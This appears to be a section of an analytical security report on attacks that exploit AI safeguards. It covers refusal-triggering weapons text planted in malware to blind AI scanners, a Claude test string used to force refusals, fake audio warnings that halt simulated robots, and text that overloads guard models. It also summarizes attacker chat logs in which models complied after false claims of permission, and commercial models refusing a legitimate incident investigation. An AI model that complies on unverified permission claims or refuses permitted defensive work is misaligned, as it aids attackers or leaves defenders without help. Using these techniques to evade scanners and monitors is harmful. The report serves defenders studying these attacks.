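We can't estimate from these cases how often fixes fail. Reporters have nothing to write about when a fix works, and researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Suppose a company closes 50 leaks in a year and outsiders reopen three of them. The public would read three stories about failed fixes and hardly hear about the other 47. People would get the same impression if the company had closed only four leaks and outsiders had reopened three.

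Researchers found almost all the bypasses of ChatGPT's and Claude's link rules. Some receive rewards for finding flaws, and some work for companies that sell protection, such as Radware, whose posts invite readers to try its product for securing AI agents. OpenAI fixed the flaws, which suggests the findings were sound, but these incentives affect which flaws come to light. A researcher gains a reputation by breaking a well-known company's newest safeguard, while a thief might settle for an older product that has no safeguard.

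Researchers also report what they find and usually wait for a fix before they publish. Babo's method stayed private for more than three months. A criminal who discovered it during that time would have had no reason to tell anyone, and the published accounts don't show whether any criminal discovered it. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses to follow the instructions, but the company can count only the attacks it notices.

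The dates in these records do not show whether anyone predicted a fix. Babo sent his report eight days after the news of ShadowLeak but about seven weeks after OpenAI had fixed the flaw, which he already knew about because he had helped find it. Without his notes, an outsider could not tell whether he thought of the prepared addresses in June, in August or the day before he sent the report.

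## Malware that sets off AI safety refusals

A malicious file can show what defence its author expected. In 2026, security researchers found malware containing passages about weapons. The passages had no effect when the program ran, and were apparently meant to make an AI model inspecting the file refuse to continue.

### How a refusal becomes a gap

Most programmers build software partly from packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people have published. JavaScript programmers usually get them from a registry called npm, and Python programmers from one called PyPI. A malicious package can steal passwords from everyone who installs it, so many companies scan packages before installing them. Attackers respond by scrambling their code so that it becomes readable only when it runs. Scrambled code gets past many fixed scanning rules, but a language model can often tell that it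 is suspicious and explain why.

A scanner of this kind sends the model an instruction to look for malware, followed by the file. Ordinary software then turns the model's reply into a decision. If the model refuses, it gives no verdict, and a carelessly written scanner may treat the file as clean. For example, the scanner might block a package only if the reply includes the word "malicious", which a refusal does not contain.

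Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, contrasts refusal triggers with the usual prompt injection against scanners, which tells the model to report that the file is safe. A refusal trigger only has to resemble material that the safeguards block, without convincing the model of anything.

### The June 2026 package campaign

The best-documented case is a campaign that spread through the npm and PyPI registries in June 2026. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 malicious releases, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. The malware searched programmers' computers for passwords and access keys, including the keys programmers use to publish their packages. The attackers could use those publishing keys to release more malware under a trusted name.

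The main malicious file began with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The comment contained fake instructions to an AI system and material that AI safeguards would probably block. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes this material as text about nuclear and biological weapons. The scrambled malware followed the comment.

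Socket thinks this could make a poorly designed scanner refuse, lose track of its task or reach a verdict before it gets to the malware. But the company calls it "not a magical bypass", because conventional checks still work. The attackers didn't rely on it alone. In some packages, they hid the code that starts the malware in a compiled component, which a reviewer who reads only the Python source would miss. Another package contained only a loader, which searched the computer for a malicious file that had to arrive some other way.

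Socket's AI scanner correctly described the package with the loader, but that package did not include the file with the comment. This result therefore doesn't show whether the comment would have made the scanner refuse.

Other defences caught packages from the campaign quickly. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers published six packages within a minute on June 8, and that the company quarantined all six within half an hour. One clue was that the attackers had used a JavaScript tool to upload Python packages. A scanner can notice this without reading the file.

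### One file, several models

Cohen and other researchers at the security company JFrog gave one file from the campaign to several models. They used chatbots, an agent, and the API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model), and also ran models on their own computers.

| Model | How JFrog used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode tested, including the chatbot and the agent Claude Code | Blocked |
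| Gemini | API | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Modes not listed separately | Identified the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | On JFrog's own computer | Identified the malware and the planted text |

Cohen attributes the difference to safety classifiers that are separate from the model. When JFrog watched blocked answers appear, the output mentioned the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the classifier replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. Gemini could evidently analyse the file in both modes, but a classifier on its API stopped the answer.

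A company that tests a model in its chatbot and then builds a scanner on the API could miss this problem. The chatbot test would have suggested that Gemini was safe to use. A more capable model wouldn't help, since the classifier would still block its answer.

JFrog tested only one file and doesn't report how often it repeated each test. Companies also adjust their classifiers, so the same setups might give different results now.

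Models without a separate classifier can also refuse because of their training. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such refusals to help programmers stop others from copying their code with AI. Its tool makes changes that don't affect how a program runs, such as adding alarming comments, giving variables names that suggest weapons, or inserting insecure code that never executes. An automated search looks for the most effective combination of three changes.

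On 100 Python programs, the search raised CodeLlama's refusal rate to 84%, compared with 21% for random combinations. The rate for a small DeepSeek model rose from 26% to 70%, but a third model, CodeGemma, never refused. The search had used these three models but not GPT-4o, which still refused more than 40% of the time. In one example, a larger DeepSeek model identified the decoy code and removed it. Most of these models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the results show that an attacker can search for refusal triggers automatically.

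### GuardBreaker

UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, has also used a refusal trigger. The security company ESET found it in a script from an attack on a Ukrainian target, in a comment that posed as a request for help with a nuclear weapon. The script ran early in the attack to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that downloads further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

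Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy companies. UAC-0099 has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 thought the target's defences might include an AI system. This seems reasonable, since the comment has no other obvious use and the group had recently checked victims' computers for well-known analysis tools. But a comment takes almost no effort to add. The group may have known that the target used an AI scanner, or it may have copied a trick that had been in the news in case it worked.

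The company also describes other ways to stop a model from finishing its work. One npm package repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. The malicious code came after the repetitions, where the model might never reach it.

### Whether the malware authors anticipated anything

These attackers predicted how an AI system would react to a file, but they didn't need to predict any change in the defence. Chatbots have refused to help with nuclear weapons for years, and anyone can check that they still do. UAC-0099 and the June malware's developers were therefore adaptive attackers, even if they had to guess whether a particular victim used an AI scanner.

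An attacker who anticipates defenders' responses might instead poison the training data for the next classifier so that it blocks some harmless kind of text, and then put that text in malware. Or they might expect a company to tighten its filters after a publicized incident and choose a trigger that only the stricter filter would block. The researchers who examined these files found nothing of this kind. Existing filters already block plenty of text that attackers can use, especially where a developer blocks a wide safety margin, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

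Also, no infection is publicly known to have succeeded because a scanner refused. Socket and ESET describe what the text was probably for, and Cohen shows that it blocked some models, but none of them names a victim whose scanner refused the file and then let it through. Such cases could easily go unnoticed, because a victim would have to check the scanner's saved replies after discovering the infection, and a scanner that treats refusals as clean results may not save them.

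### The test string that stopped Claude

Until the spring of 2026, an attacker could stop Claude without writing about weapons, by using a fixed string of characters that Anthropic had published and that always made the model refuse. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string was a testing tool. Claude's classifiers can interrupt an answer halfway through without explanation, and programmers needed a reliable way to check that their software handled this.

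The string worked wherever Claude read it, so an attacker could put it in a support ticket, a log file or a shared conversation. If the software sent the whole conversation back to Claude with each new message, every later request failed too, until someone removed the string. The string could also reveal which company's model a product used, because only Claude would stop. Frichette notes that malware authors had also used it.

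Some website owners used the string to keep Claude away from their pages. The blogger aphyr found that Claude would end a conversation when it read a page containing the string, depending on how the page formatted it. The effect was also hard to test, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of requesting the current one. These owners get no forbidden help and may only want to be left alone, but they use the same method as the malware authors.

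By May 2026, Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer caused a refusal. The fix was easy because the string had no meaning outside testing. Text about weapons is much harder, since a classifier that ignored it in files would also ignore it when somebody used a file to ask for real help with weapons.

Anyone who relied on the string could have guessed that Anthropic would eventually disable it and prepared a replacement that was harder to disable. The June campaign began within weeks of the change and used such a replacement, the weapons text. But the timing is weak evidence that anyone planned for the string's removal, because the weapons text also stops other companies' models, and attackers could have chosen it for that reason alone.

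### The refusals at Hugging Face

Refusals can delay defenders even if the attacker never considered that refusals might occur. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then stole passwords and keys and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

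The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work.

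Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen passwords in the log from reaching another company.

Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, says the refusals delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was, and it had already detected the attack with a different AI system. The total delay may have been short, although a company with no other model ready would have lost more time.

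Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the attacker planned the refusals. The log was full of attack code because it recorded the agents' attack. But the account is now public, and another attacker could deliberately leave material that triggers refusals where investigators will collect it. Cisco Talos warns that attackers might trigger safeguards and derail an investigation, either deliberately or by accident.

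### False alarms in robots

Attackers can also trigger cautious responses other than refusal. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied robots that stop when someone warns them of danger. They simulated a home robot controlled by a language model and gave the model an image of a room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. They inserted short false warnings into the transcript, as an attacker could with a hidden loudspeaker.

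They tried seven sets of instructions on four models. One set told the model to trust what it heard, and the others used various precautions. The strictest told it to treat all audio as unreliable. These are the results for the five most effective warnings:

| Model | Robot stops, audio trusted | Robot stops, audio distrusted | Any disruption, audio distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
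| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

The last column includes cases where the robot called a person unnecessarily or paused to acknowledge the warning. Qwen usually paused, announcing that it would ignore the warning instead of doing its task. It often did this without an attack too, and the false warnings added only 31.5 percentage points.

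Instructing the robots to distrust audio also made them ignore real danger. All four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. The models have only a transcript, and a true warning can use exactly the same words as a false one.

Three different false warnings stopped the robot more often than the same warning given three times (79% to 98% of trials, depending on the model, versus 29% to 80%). The models seemed to treat different warnings as separate evidence of the same emergency. Warnings about problems the camera could not show, such as an overheating motor, also worked better than a report of a visible spill.

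The robots seem to stop mostly because they follow instructions, which makes them a looser parallel to the malware than they first appear. Safety training was not the main cause. The researchers also tested a version of Qwen without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials overall, compared with 13.8% for the normal version.

The experiment did not use real robots, and someone close enough to hide a loudspeaker could often just unplug the robot. The attack would be more worrying if someone took over an online speech-recognition service that many robots use.

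### Overloading the models that guard agents

An attacker can also keep a safeguard from reaching a verdict by giving it too much to analyze. Many AI agents have a guard model, a second language model that reviews each action before the agent takes it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote text that resembles the guard's safety checklist but demands far more analysis. If an attacker places such text on a web page or in a document that the agent reads, the guard reads it too and starts working through the extra steps.

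The researchers developed the text on one small open guard model and tested it on eight models in all. It made them write 13 to 63 times as much analysis as usual because it looks like part of the guard's job. Six earlier methods of overloading language models, which mostly distract them with unrelated puzzles, made Claude 3.5 Haiku write at most 1.2 times as much as usual.

In a system where several agents worked together, attacks through the agents' messages slowed checks by a factor of eight on average. In the worst case, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. When the agents shared one guard, a single poisoned document made the other agents wait about two minutes.

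One possible remedy is a time limit on each check, but the developer must decide what happens when it expires. If the system allows the action, it fails open, like a scanner that treats a refusal as a clean result. If it blocks the action, it fails closed. Zhou and colleagues tested both options using an agent with ten shopping tasks and a 30-second limit per check. The agent completed five tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed six when the system failed open and three when it failed closed.

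With only ten tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The agent's actions are more informative. When the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and placed an order in 11 steps, and the guard timed out on 10 of its checks. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

Two of the paper's other findings are weaker. The researchers argue that more capable guards do worse because they follow the false checklist more faithfully. But in their web test, GPT-4o-mini slowed down by a factor of 27.6, while the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down by a factor of only 6.9. They also report an 18-fold increase in the text generated by a guard for desktop agents, but they got it by forcing the guard to continue past the point where it would normally stop, which an outsider who can only plant text couldn't do.

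### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for malware scanners to stop treating a refusal as a pass. Cohen recommends sending refused files to another kind of check or to a person. He also suggests treating text meant to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign, so that adding a refusal trigger makes a file more conspicuous.

Reviewing refused files takes staff time. Suppose a company scans 10,000 harmless files a week, the model refuses 0.5% of them, and a person needs 20 minutes for each refusal. That is 50 files and about 17 hours of work a week. An attacker who published 500 harmless packages with refusal triggers could add about 167 hours and get a malicious file through while the reviewers were busy. ESET mentions a similar tactic, in which attackers push an AI agent towards actions that need human approval and take advantage of the delay. The company could automatically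 reject every file that contains refusal triggers, but it would lose some legitimate packages, perhaps including biology software that discusses dangerous viruses.

A scanner could also delete comments before it sends a file to the model. With almost no effort, this would have removed the triggers in both the June malware and the UAC-0099 script. However, an attacker could easily move the text into variable names, as Rao and colleagues did. Cohen's advice to mark the file clearly as data may help with the model itself, but probably not with a separate classifier, which evaluates the whole input.

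Using several models helps only if they don't all refuse the same file. In JFrog's test, Claude and Gemini both refused when used through their APIs. A company should therefore have at least one model that runs without an outside classifier, ideally on its own computers. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. But Cisco Talos points out that most security teams can't afford the computing power and specialists to run the most capable models themselves. It suggests using a commercial model first and sending only refused requests to a local one. To find out whether this is worth the expense, companies can measure how often their models refuse requests.

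Refusal triggers don't affect checks that don't use AI. The file JFrog tested came in a package that was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe code and don't need to run anything. Yet the package started a program during installation, which a simple rule can detect. Juraj Janosik of ESET told Help Net Security that such checks may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. But they also miss some attacks. The June attackers kept changing how they delivered the malware, which can defeat rules written for an earlier version. Companies began using language models partly to catch what the rules miss, so they need both.

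A developer could vary what happens after a guard model times out, depending on the action. An agent could open another page without a check, for example, but have to wait for a person to approve a payment. An attacker could still delay payments, but could no longer get one through unchecked. For robots, Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying who is speaking before the words reach the model, or using separate safety hardware, though they tested neither.

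AI companies could also give vetted defenders looser filters. Anthropic already limits the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. The vetting has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can claim to be a defender. Such claims don't even seem to help honest users. Scale Labs found that models refused 21.8% of security requests that mentioned authorization, and 13.7% of those requests after researchers removed the mention.

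Vetting takes time, so a company that applies during an attack may get access too late. Small organisations may not qualify. Looser filters also give attackers more reason to steal a defender's account. The June malware searched victims' computers for the settings of their AI programming tools, along with passwords and access keys. If it found working credentials for a vetted account, the attackers could use the less restricted model.

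## What attackers' own records show

Some attackers have left more detailed records of their thinking than a comment in a malicious file. Researchers have read attackers' conversations with AI tools and work reports that attackers asked chatbots to edit. One well-known jailbreaker has also publicly given a reason for withholding a method.

### Logs that attackers left online

AI programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of the user's requests on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of logs from people it suspected of malicious activity. They had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

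Some of these people wrote malicious software, some ran frauds or bulk-mail campaigns, and others looked for security flaws. Cisco Talos thinks one was a legitimate researcher, who had a detailed list of the systems a company had authorized outsiders to test and the reward for each kind of flaw. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the person had a client or had invented one to persuade the model.

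The records are also incomplete. One French-speaking operator collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, but the researchers found only instruction files, tools and results, with no conversations. A Turkish speaker who secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines often asked an AI to manage servers, but the mining tools don't appear in the recovered conversations.

### Claims of permission

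Cisco Talos found no sophisticated tricks for getting past refusals. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Attackers said that they owned the target, or that they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of security flaws. Some split up their work so that no single request looked alarming. These cases show how the exchanges went:

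| Operator | What the model did | What the operator did next |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Agreed after some questions, then objected once the basic tool was finished | Kept insisting that the machines involved were their own |
| Sender of bulk email | Described the messages as close to phishing | Claimed that the recipients were users of their own site, and the model dropped its objection |
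| Spanish speaker attacking apps inside Telegram | Resisted looking for flaws | Switched to a model without safeguards, which complied |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Refused to run one exploit without written authorization | Claimed in other conversations to own the site, and got help with attacks |
| Novice hoping for bug bounties | Often demanded proof of permission | Repeated that this was a bug bounty, which sometimes worked |

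Cisco Talos concludes that the safeguards accomplished little, but its cases show mixed results. The first operator apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions and knew little about programming. Once the model started objecting, the operator had to persuade it again for each repair to the tool. The study doesn't report how many attackers it covers or how many requests the models refused, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. Some of the claims of permission may also have been true.

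It is also hard to know how much the claims helped. Scale Labs found that models refused security requests more often when the requests mentioned authorization, which seems to contradict the logs. Both findings could be right, because a model might refuse more often when someone brings up permission unasked, yet accept the same claim in answer to its own question. Attackers who keep trying until something works will also leave logs that end in success, whether or not the claims helped.

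Two groups prepared for AI models to refuse their requests. A Russian-speaking fraud operator stored a general claim of permission in the AI tool's memory so that it would apply to later sessions. The developers of Hephaestus, an automated toolkit for breaking into computer systems, wrote its instructions in neutral language and gave each AI agent only a small part of the operation. Both were adaptive attackers, because they designed their methods around models' existing refusals of openly malicious requests.

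None of the people in the published cases discusses how a developer might change its safeguards. They had little reason to, since a short false claim was often enough to get past the existing ones. Some also had little to fear from a ban. Axios reports that a few appeared to be using stolen company accounts, and the Spanish speaker had found a model that would not refuse.

### Text without em dashes

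Other attackers have tried to hide their use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from its writing. People online had been discussing em dashes for months as a possible sign of AI text.

OpenAI is unsure what caused the change, but says the scammers may have been responding to its disruption of their networks or to the public discussion. It also says the missing dashes suggest the scammers knew about the discussion, though this wouldn't show that the discussion caused the change.

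The discussion seems the more likely cause. Removing dashes hides nothing from OpenAI, which can read the request to remove them. It could only help fool the people who receive the messages, or a website that checks for AI text.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) that also avoided or removed em dashes. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and at least one of its articles appeared online almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but without the dashes. The other promoted Russian interests in Africa. Its operator sometimes asked for text without em dashes and in the style of a human journalist. In an article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had removed the dashes afterwards and left the text garbled. Groups with such different aims probably made the same change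 because they had heard the same public advice.

These were reactions to a sign that readers already knew about. An attacker who was thinking ahead would have tried to work out which sign readers would look for next and removed it too.

### Operations that changed after exposure

A Russian operation called Stop News provides better evidence that exposure can change an attacker's behaviour. When OpenAI first described it in October 2024, it was using an unusually large number of AI-generated images. It later returned to ChatGPT but mostly asked for text. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, also found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their reports.

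The timing suggests the operators were responding to the reports, but they don't seem to have been hiding their use of AI. They were also posting videos with an AI-generated newsreader, apparently made with another company's tools, so they may just have switched from pictures to video. Neither the pictures nor the videos drew much of an audience. Their main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025.

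Attackers can also respond to a ban or a refusal by using a different model. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to an actor it had disrupted the year before. The actor might have moved to Anthropic's model because of OpenAI's ban, or might have been using both companies' models all along.

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to other reports the user wrote, the user's teams also ran Chinese models on their own computers, so the refusal probably caused little delay.

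Scammers have to explain bans to their victims. After WhatsApp removed one network's fake investment groups, the scammers began generating messages that blamed the removal on false reports by a competitor. OpenAI says scammers very often respond to disruption by starting again and changing some of their behaviour.

All of these were reactions to something a defender had already done. According to OpenAI, the scammers started writing their excuse after WhatsApp acted, though they could have prepared it beforehand.

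### Plans for bans and takedowns

Stronger evidence of planning ahead comes from work reports that operators asked ChatGPT to write or edit. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans online and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. In OpenAI's summary, one of the group's stated objectives was to keep its social media accounts going by "anticipating platform enforcement".

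One report analysed how Facebook recommends posts and handles complaints. It stressed creating backup accounts and keeping their activities separate so that Facebook would not notice the same people were running them.

This is close to proof of anticipation, because the operators wrote down what they expected the defender to do and how they would cope with it. A backup account is useful mainly to someone who expects to lose the first one. But Facebook regularly removes fake accounts, so the operators only had to expect it to keep enforcing its rules, not predict a new safeguard. The plan also concerned a social media company's bans, not an AI developer's fixes. The operators gave ChatGPT their plans, so they seem to have worried less about OpenAI, which banned them.

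Others also left such material where OpenAI could find it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, has sections on the internal reporting of a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

The law-enforcement user described how to turn a platform's rules against other people. According to this user's prompts, operators on X posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, then filed thousands of complaints about his answers when he argued back. The user claimed that this led X to restrict Hui's account. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account, but couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the complaints.

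Other prompts described ways to get dissidents' accounts removed by triggering automatic enforcement on several platforms. In one case, a Chinese security official reportedly said that operators had forged US county court documents and shown them to a social media company in the hope of a takedown. The official added that they had not completed the attempt.

False complaints achieve little unless the platform acts on them, so anyone who files thousands is counting on it to do so. But the tactic is adaptive, because it exploits a defence already in place, as a refusal trigger does. It is also the closest parallel in these records to an attack that makes an AI safeguard block harmless users. If an AI company automatically suspended accounts after a few blocked requests, an attacker might get a victim suspended by planting refusal triggers in documents the victim was likely to give the model.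 A developer could reduce this risk by having a person check whether the blocked text came from the user or from a file.

Attackers can even invent the incident. From late 2025, a network of fake accounts on X claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, which OpenAI says was entirely false. The company linked these accounts to a second Chinese operation, which criticized US tariffs and technology policy. A convincing false report could provoke a hurried fix, just as a real one could. But OpenAI thinks the aim was to damage its reputation, and it found no evidence that any popular, genuine account repeated the claims.

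### A jailbreak withheld for fear of a ban

In July 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator withheld a method, citing fear of more model bans. The fear was understandable because Fable 5 had been suspended just the month before, when the US government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026).

Pliny predicted a response and changed his plans because of it, so he fits the definition of anticipation better than anyone in the logs. But he was worried about a ban, not about how a developer would repair its safeguards, and he wanted to avoid the response rather than exploit it. He was also seeking disclosure, while a criminal with a working jailbreak would have good reason to keep it secret.

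Outsiders can't test a secret method, so the announcement is weak evidence that the jailbreak worked. Pliny's record is another reason for caution. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that he claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 soon after its release in June, and that Anthropic said his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. He may also have kept the method secret to keep it working for longer, not only because he feared bans.

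Pliny said he was worried about losing access to the models altogether. The model of optimal delay, in which an attacker waits for a better AI model, doesn't include this reason. The June suspension gives people who share his worry a reason to keep quiet, but it also gives anyone who wants to hurt an AI company or its customers a reason to publish a jailbreak immediately, since they can predict the same loss of access.

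### Jailbreaks from 2023

Many other jailbreaks are easy to find. The security company Bitsight studied forums, code repositories and Telegram channels from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that prompts from 2023 were still circulating. Her example is a forum post that offered a ChatGPT jailbreak for free.

The research doesn't show that these three-year-old jailbreaks still work, so it doesn't establish that developers have failed to block them. Stevens says many of the early ones were unverified and often failed. People can keep copying a prompt long after it has stopped working, and newcomers may not know that it has. Some old prompts may still work on models with weaker safeguards. The free offer shows that people share old jailbreaks, but not that anyone pays for them.

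Stevens also found people moving from single prompts to repeatable procedures that retry failed attempts and test several models. Someone who sets this up expects individual jailbreaks to fail often. They don't need to know why one will fail or what the developer will do next, because they can try another. When fixes are frequent, this may take less effort than trying to predict them.

### Which attackers leave records

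The Cisco Talos logs come from attackers who made mistakes, and attackers who plan around a developer's next fix are probably more careful than most. Suppose 10 of 100 attackers plan this far ahead. If each planner has a 1% chance of exposing their logs and each of the other 90 has a 20% chance, researchers would expect to find logs from 18 ordinary attackers but would have only about a 10% chance of finding logs from even one planner. These numbers are invented, but a study could easily miss planners in this way even if they were fairly common.

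The logs are also unlikely to contain attackers' long-term plans. People mostly ask a programming tool to write code or fix an error, which doesn't require explaining their strategy. A careful attacker would be especially reluctant to describe a plan against OpenAI in ChatGPT. Such a plan is more likely to be in private messages between people, or in conversations with a model on the attacker's own computer, which no AI company can read.

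AI companies see more of what their own users do, but they choose what to publish. By October 2025, OpenAI had publicly reported on more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024. Outsiders can't check how well these cases represent the misuse OpenAI found, or the misuse it missed. A company may prefer to publish cases that show its safeguards working. It also has a good security reason to withhold a case in which an attacker correctly predicted a fix, at least until the company has changed its methods.

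Commercial and political interests can also affect the choice. OpenAI needs new data centers, and its June 2026 report covered foreign criticism of data centers and false claims about its own product. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that the operations exploited genuine public concerns and had little effect. Cisco and Bitsight sell security services, so they benefit when companies worry about AI-assisted attacks. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the specific exchanges and documents the companies describe than to their general conclusions, though they don't make the findings false.

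Operators also have an incentive to exaggerate in their own reports to a superior or a client. OpenAI could match some of the law-enforcement user's claims to public evidence, including a rare hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi and a website that published dissidents' personal details. It couldn't prove or disprove the rest. The user did record some failures, which makes the reports somewhat more believable. Platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, and fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit made on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. Still, a claim to have manipulated a platform's enforcement needs confirmation from the platform.
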